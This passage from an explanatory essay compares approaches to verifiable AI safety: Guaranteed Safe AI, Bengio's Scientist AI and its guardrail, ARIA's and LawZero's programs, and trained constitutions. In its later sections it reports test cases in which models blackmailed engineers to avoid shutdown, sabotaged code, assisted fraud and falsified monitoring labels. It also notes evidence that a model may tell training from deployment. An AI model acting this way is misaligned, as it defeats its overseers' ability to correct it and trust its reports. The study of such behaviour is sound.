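| 8 | – | – | the same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | – | – | a proved upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

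The numbers aren't comparable across columns. Strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above, but designers can mix levels within a system, for example by using a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it. RoboGuard's specification is roughly at level 4, because it uses formal logic to combine terms whose meaning depends on learned perception.

The AI that performs the task can be entirely opaque, as in Simplex, because the verifier checks it from outside. People need to understand the specification and, ideally, the world model. The proof can be unreadable because a program of a few hundred lines can check it, and people only have to trust that program.

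This design requires people to read a model of the world instead of the agent's decision procedure. Dalrymple and colleagues give chess as a reason to expect the model to be easier to read, since the rules of chess are much simpler than a method for playing it well. They acknowledge that which is easier may vary between domains. A thermostat, for example, follows a one-line rule, but the building and weather it responds to are complicated.

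### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a coauthor of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, has also proposed *Scientist AI*, which would understand the world without pursuing goals in it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) argues that such an AI is possible and would be much safer than one that pursues goals. Scientist AI has a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses them to answer questions with probabilities. It could help human scientists, or serve as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm.

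*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in more detail. Software first rewrites the training data to separate facts from claims, a step called *contextualization*. Suppose a novel contains the line "I must not let them switch me off." A language model that learns to continue such text may also learn to act on the same goal. In the rewritten data, the line becomes a record that a character in the novel said these words. A neural network called the *Predictor* then learns to explain why the record exists, just as it would explain a thermometer reading.

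Training brings the Predictor's answers closer to the probabilities that the data justify:

Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, data)

Here, y is a statement, such as "this drug lowers blood pressure", x is the context, and Q is the Predictor's answer. Training never rewards an answer for its effects after release. A system rewarded for users' approval can learn to flatter them, and one rewarded for accurate forecasts could learn to make its forecasts come true. Even an honest election forecast can affect the vote, so the 2025 paper suggests asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the AI has no influence.

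If the system needs to act, *scaffolding* (ordinary code that people can audit) decides when to query the Predictor and what to do with its answers. The scaffolding withholds an output if

log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) > α

where p₁ is the predicted probability of harm if the system releases the output, p₀ is the probability if it abstains, and α is a threshold that people set. If releasing the output raises the risk from 0.1 to 1 percent, the left side is about 2.3. An increase from one in a million to one in 100,000 also scores about 2.3, so whoever sets α has to decide whether such different risks deserve the same treatment.

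Guaranteed Safe AI favors a readable world model and lets the agent be a black box, while Scientist AI lets a neural network model the world and confines action to readable code. Scientist AI's Predictor can show some of its reasoning, because it sometimes reaches an answer by using intermediate statements in plain language. These statements contribute to the result, unlike Waymo's list of objects, but the network still estimates how likely each one is.

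Bengio and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. They reason that a catastrophe would require many coordinated errors, and that nothing in training favors them. For example, suppose a disaster requires the Predictor to underestimate the risk in 20 queries, each with a 10 percent chance of error. The probability of all 20 errors is 10⁻²⁰ if they are independent, but it could be close to 10 percent if a single blind spot causes them all.

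The proof assumes that dangerous Predictors are rare and that training doesn't drive toward them. These assumptions need evidence from real training runs, especially since the guardrail relies on the same Predictor it checks. The proof also doesn't cover deliberate misuse or errors caused by too little data or computing power.

### What ARIA and LawZero have done so far

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to a program called Safeguarded AI. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would use scientific world models and mathematical proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. Dalrymple directed the program, which began in 2024.

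The plan has changed twice since then. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says the program canceled its funding for specialized machine learning because leading models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. He also says he would probably have rejected every applicant. The program moved £18 million to tools for writing models and checking proofs.

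ARIA then canceled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the program had hoped to show a safer way to deploy AI while the riskiest models might still be unavailable to the public, but that AI had advanced too quickly for this. Nora Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the program also changed course because timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

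The program now offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team that builds a verified security product, and a second team will attack the results, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. There is some precedent in an earlier DARPA program, which put formally verified software on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The software withstood sustained attacks by testers.

ARIA never got far enough to test whether a gatekeeper would work, so these changes aren't evidence that one would fail. Some early projects on physical systems continue. In one, researchers have interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of the chain's processes. But Safeguarded AI has not yet provided the demonstration that would answer the main objections to the idea.

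The verifier has advanced the most. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). A person reading one line per second without a break would need almost six years to finish them, so this work depends on programs that check proofs.

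Software libraries, though, are a relatively easy case for the other two components, the world model and the specification. A processor's instructions have documented effects, and a property such as "never writes outside its own memory" has an exact meaning. Ammann warns in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that getting the specification and assumptions right remains hard even for software.

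Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. LawZero's *Research* lists both the safety argument and an experiment on existing language models. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked the model to identify that sentence. The models could do so, often with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances imitated a common training technique, so the result suggests that a model might be able to distinguish training from ordinary use.

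That is useful safety research, but it doesn't test Scientist AI. The 2026 paper specifies what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with the guardrail. How much the design reduces performance is therefore still unknown.

### Defining harm

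Both proposals depend on the concept of harm, which people struggle to define. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that it has disputed edge cases and warn that a measurable substitute can stop working once an AI optimizes for it. For example, if a health system's AI measured harm by hospital admissions, it could reduce admissions by discouraging sick people from seeking treatment.

Bengio and colleagues went further in a 2025 paper, writing that it appears impossible to formally state the difference between right and wrong without listing every case. They compared the problem to writing laws without loopholes. Tesla's Elluswamy raised much the same objection to codifying human values for driving.

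One reply is to begin with narrower properties. A specification can require that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials, or that a DNA synthesizer can't make certain pathogens. Neither requirement depends on a general theory of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers can define safety for a whole system even when they can't define correct behavior for each part. "The car does not hit anyone" is precise enough to verify in a simulation, although nobody can write down which patterns of pixels represent a person. On the road, the car still has to detect people, as the crash in Tempe showed.

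They also argue that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the AI should do, so the difficulty isn't unique to their approach. AI could help by suggesting specifications and finding cases where two candidates conflict.

Scientist AI states the harm in ordinary language instead of defining it formally, and the Predictor estimates its probability. This should handle unusual cases better than a short formula, but the meaning of "harm" is then learned, which corresponds to level 2 on the specification scale. An inspector who reads "probability of serious injury: 0.2 percent" has to trust that the network's learned concept of "serious injury" matches what people mean by it. The learned concept may be different, as with the network that reported pedestrians as red lights.

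### World models too large to read

A model that predicts harm to people has to predict what people will do. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behavior can be both readable and highly accurate, and note that such a model would amount to an artificial general intelligence.

Their solution is to describe everything a person might do, without predicting which will happen. The verifier has to show that the system is safe in every case. Suppose a pedestrian stands 3 meters from a car's path and can move at up to 2 meters per second in any direction. This model is easy to read and contains no psychology. But the pedestrian could reach the car's path in 1.5 seconds, so a car that needs two seconds to stop might have to slow down for nearly everyone on the sidewalk. Like the safety margins in the braking example, this approach keeps the model readable but reduces performance.

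They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is a persuasive argument that accurate models can exist, but it doesn't show that people could read them, since the dangerous AI's own world model could be spread across billions of weights.

Fisher advised keeping the readable layer small, but Ammann's program assumes the models will be large. It is developing tools that would let AI write most of the material and direct human reviewers to hidden assumptions, edge cases and counterexamples. If these tools work, nobody would have to read the whole model, but people would depend on software to show them the parts that matter.

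### Proofs about a model

A proof of safety applies to the world model, but the real world may behave differently. Attackers have broken into some formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware that the proofs' assumptions ruled out.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for such errors. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality over n steps with probability at least

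(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 0.1 percent, the guaranteed probability of safety is about 90 percent over 100 steps and 37 percent over 1,000. The true probability may be much higher, because an error in the model doesn't always lead to harm. Since the guarantee weakens with each step, it favors short periods of operation with regular checks. Designers can also have the system monitor whether events match the model and switch to a simple backup controller when they don't, as in Simplex.

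They answer the broader objection by arguing that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit, so regulators and outside experts can challenge them. This seems right, although someone still has to notice what is missing, as with Uber's software.

Scientist AI has a similar limit. Its guarantee concerns the probabilities that the available data justify, so even a perfect Predictor can fail to predict a hazard that the data contain no evidence of.

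### Competition with less restricted systems

A developer who skips this work may release a more capable product sooner. Written policies roughly halved CaMeL's success on banking tasks, and a specification that covered all serious harm would probably block far more tasks. A verifier also has to reject many safe actions because it can't prove they are safe.

Defenders of Guaranteed Safe AI can argue that the design can use the best available model, however opaque, and lose only the actions that the verifier rejects. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the cost per system to fall over time, since developers could reuse specifications and verification tools, whereas they have to repeat thorough testing for each new model. Scientist AI could likewise serve as a guardrail for existing agents.

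Verification could even be a commercial advantage. Operators of power grids and clinical trials may not adopt AI without strong evidence of safety, and Ammann estimates the potential benefits in such fields at hundreds of millions of pounds a year. The objection is more serious for a general-purpose assistant, because users already accept assistants without proofs of safety, and governments are less likely to require proofs now that the prospects for an international agreement are dwindling.

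### Written constitutions and trained behavior

Instead, leading AI companies usually publish a document that describes how their models should behave, then train the models to follow it. Anthropic calls its document for Claude a constitution. Anyone can read and criticize such a document, but what the model does is determined by the network's weights, which training changes, and not by the text itself.

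Unlike formal rules, this approach lets a network apply a principle to situations nobody anticipated, without an exact definition of harm or a separate model of the world. It also keeps the full capability of end-to-end training. Whether it works depends on how well the training carries over to new situations.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) offers encouraging evidence. In earlier tests with fictional dilemmas, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. According to Anthropic's summary, quoted in skybrian-links' *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 percent of cases, but no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in this test.

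The training method matters more than the perfect score. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on cases like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training the model to advise users on their own ethical dilemmas generalized much better, although in the test the model faces the dilemma itself. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that 3 million tokens of such advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test. In one comparison, training on good responses reduced blackmail from 22 to 15 percent, and including the ethical reasoning behind the same responses reduced it to 3 percent.

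Other evidence from Anthropic is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The *Alignment Science Blog* also lists case studies in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified the labels used to monitor AI.

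These findings are compatible, since training can carry over well from one kind of dilemma and poorly from another. But an inspector can't tell which will happen by reading the constitution. A rule against deceiving users, for example, shows what the company intended, but the inspector has to test the model to find out whether it complies.

The verifier checks every proposed action against an explicit specification, whatever the agent learned in training. However, someone must express the intended meaning in terms that the world model can represent. A constitution leaves more of the interpretation to the AI model, which makes it more flexible but harder to verify.

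Developers could combine a trained model that proposes actions with a separate guardrail that checks the most dangerous ones. Some research also adds readable controls to the network itself. A method described on Anthropic's blog confines knowledge with dangerous uses to separate modules, which developers can switch off. This lets them limit what a model knows, but they must still rely on training to shape its goals.
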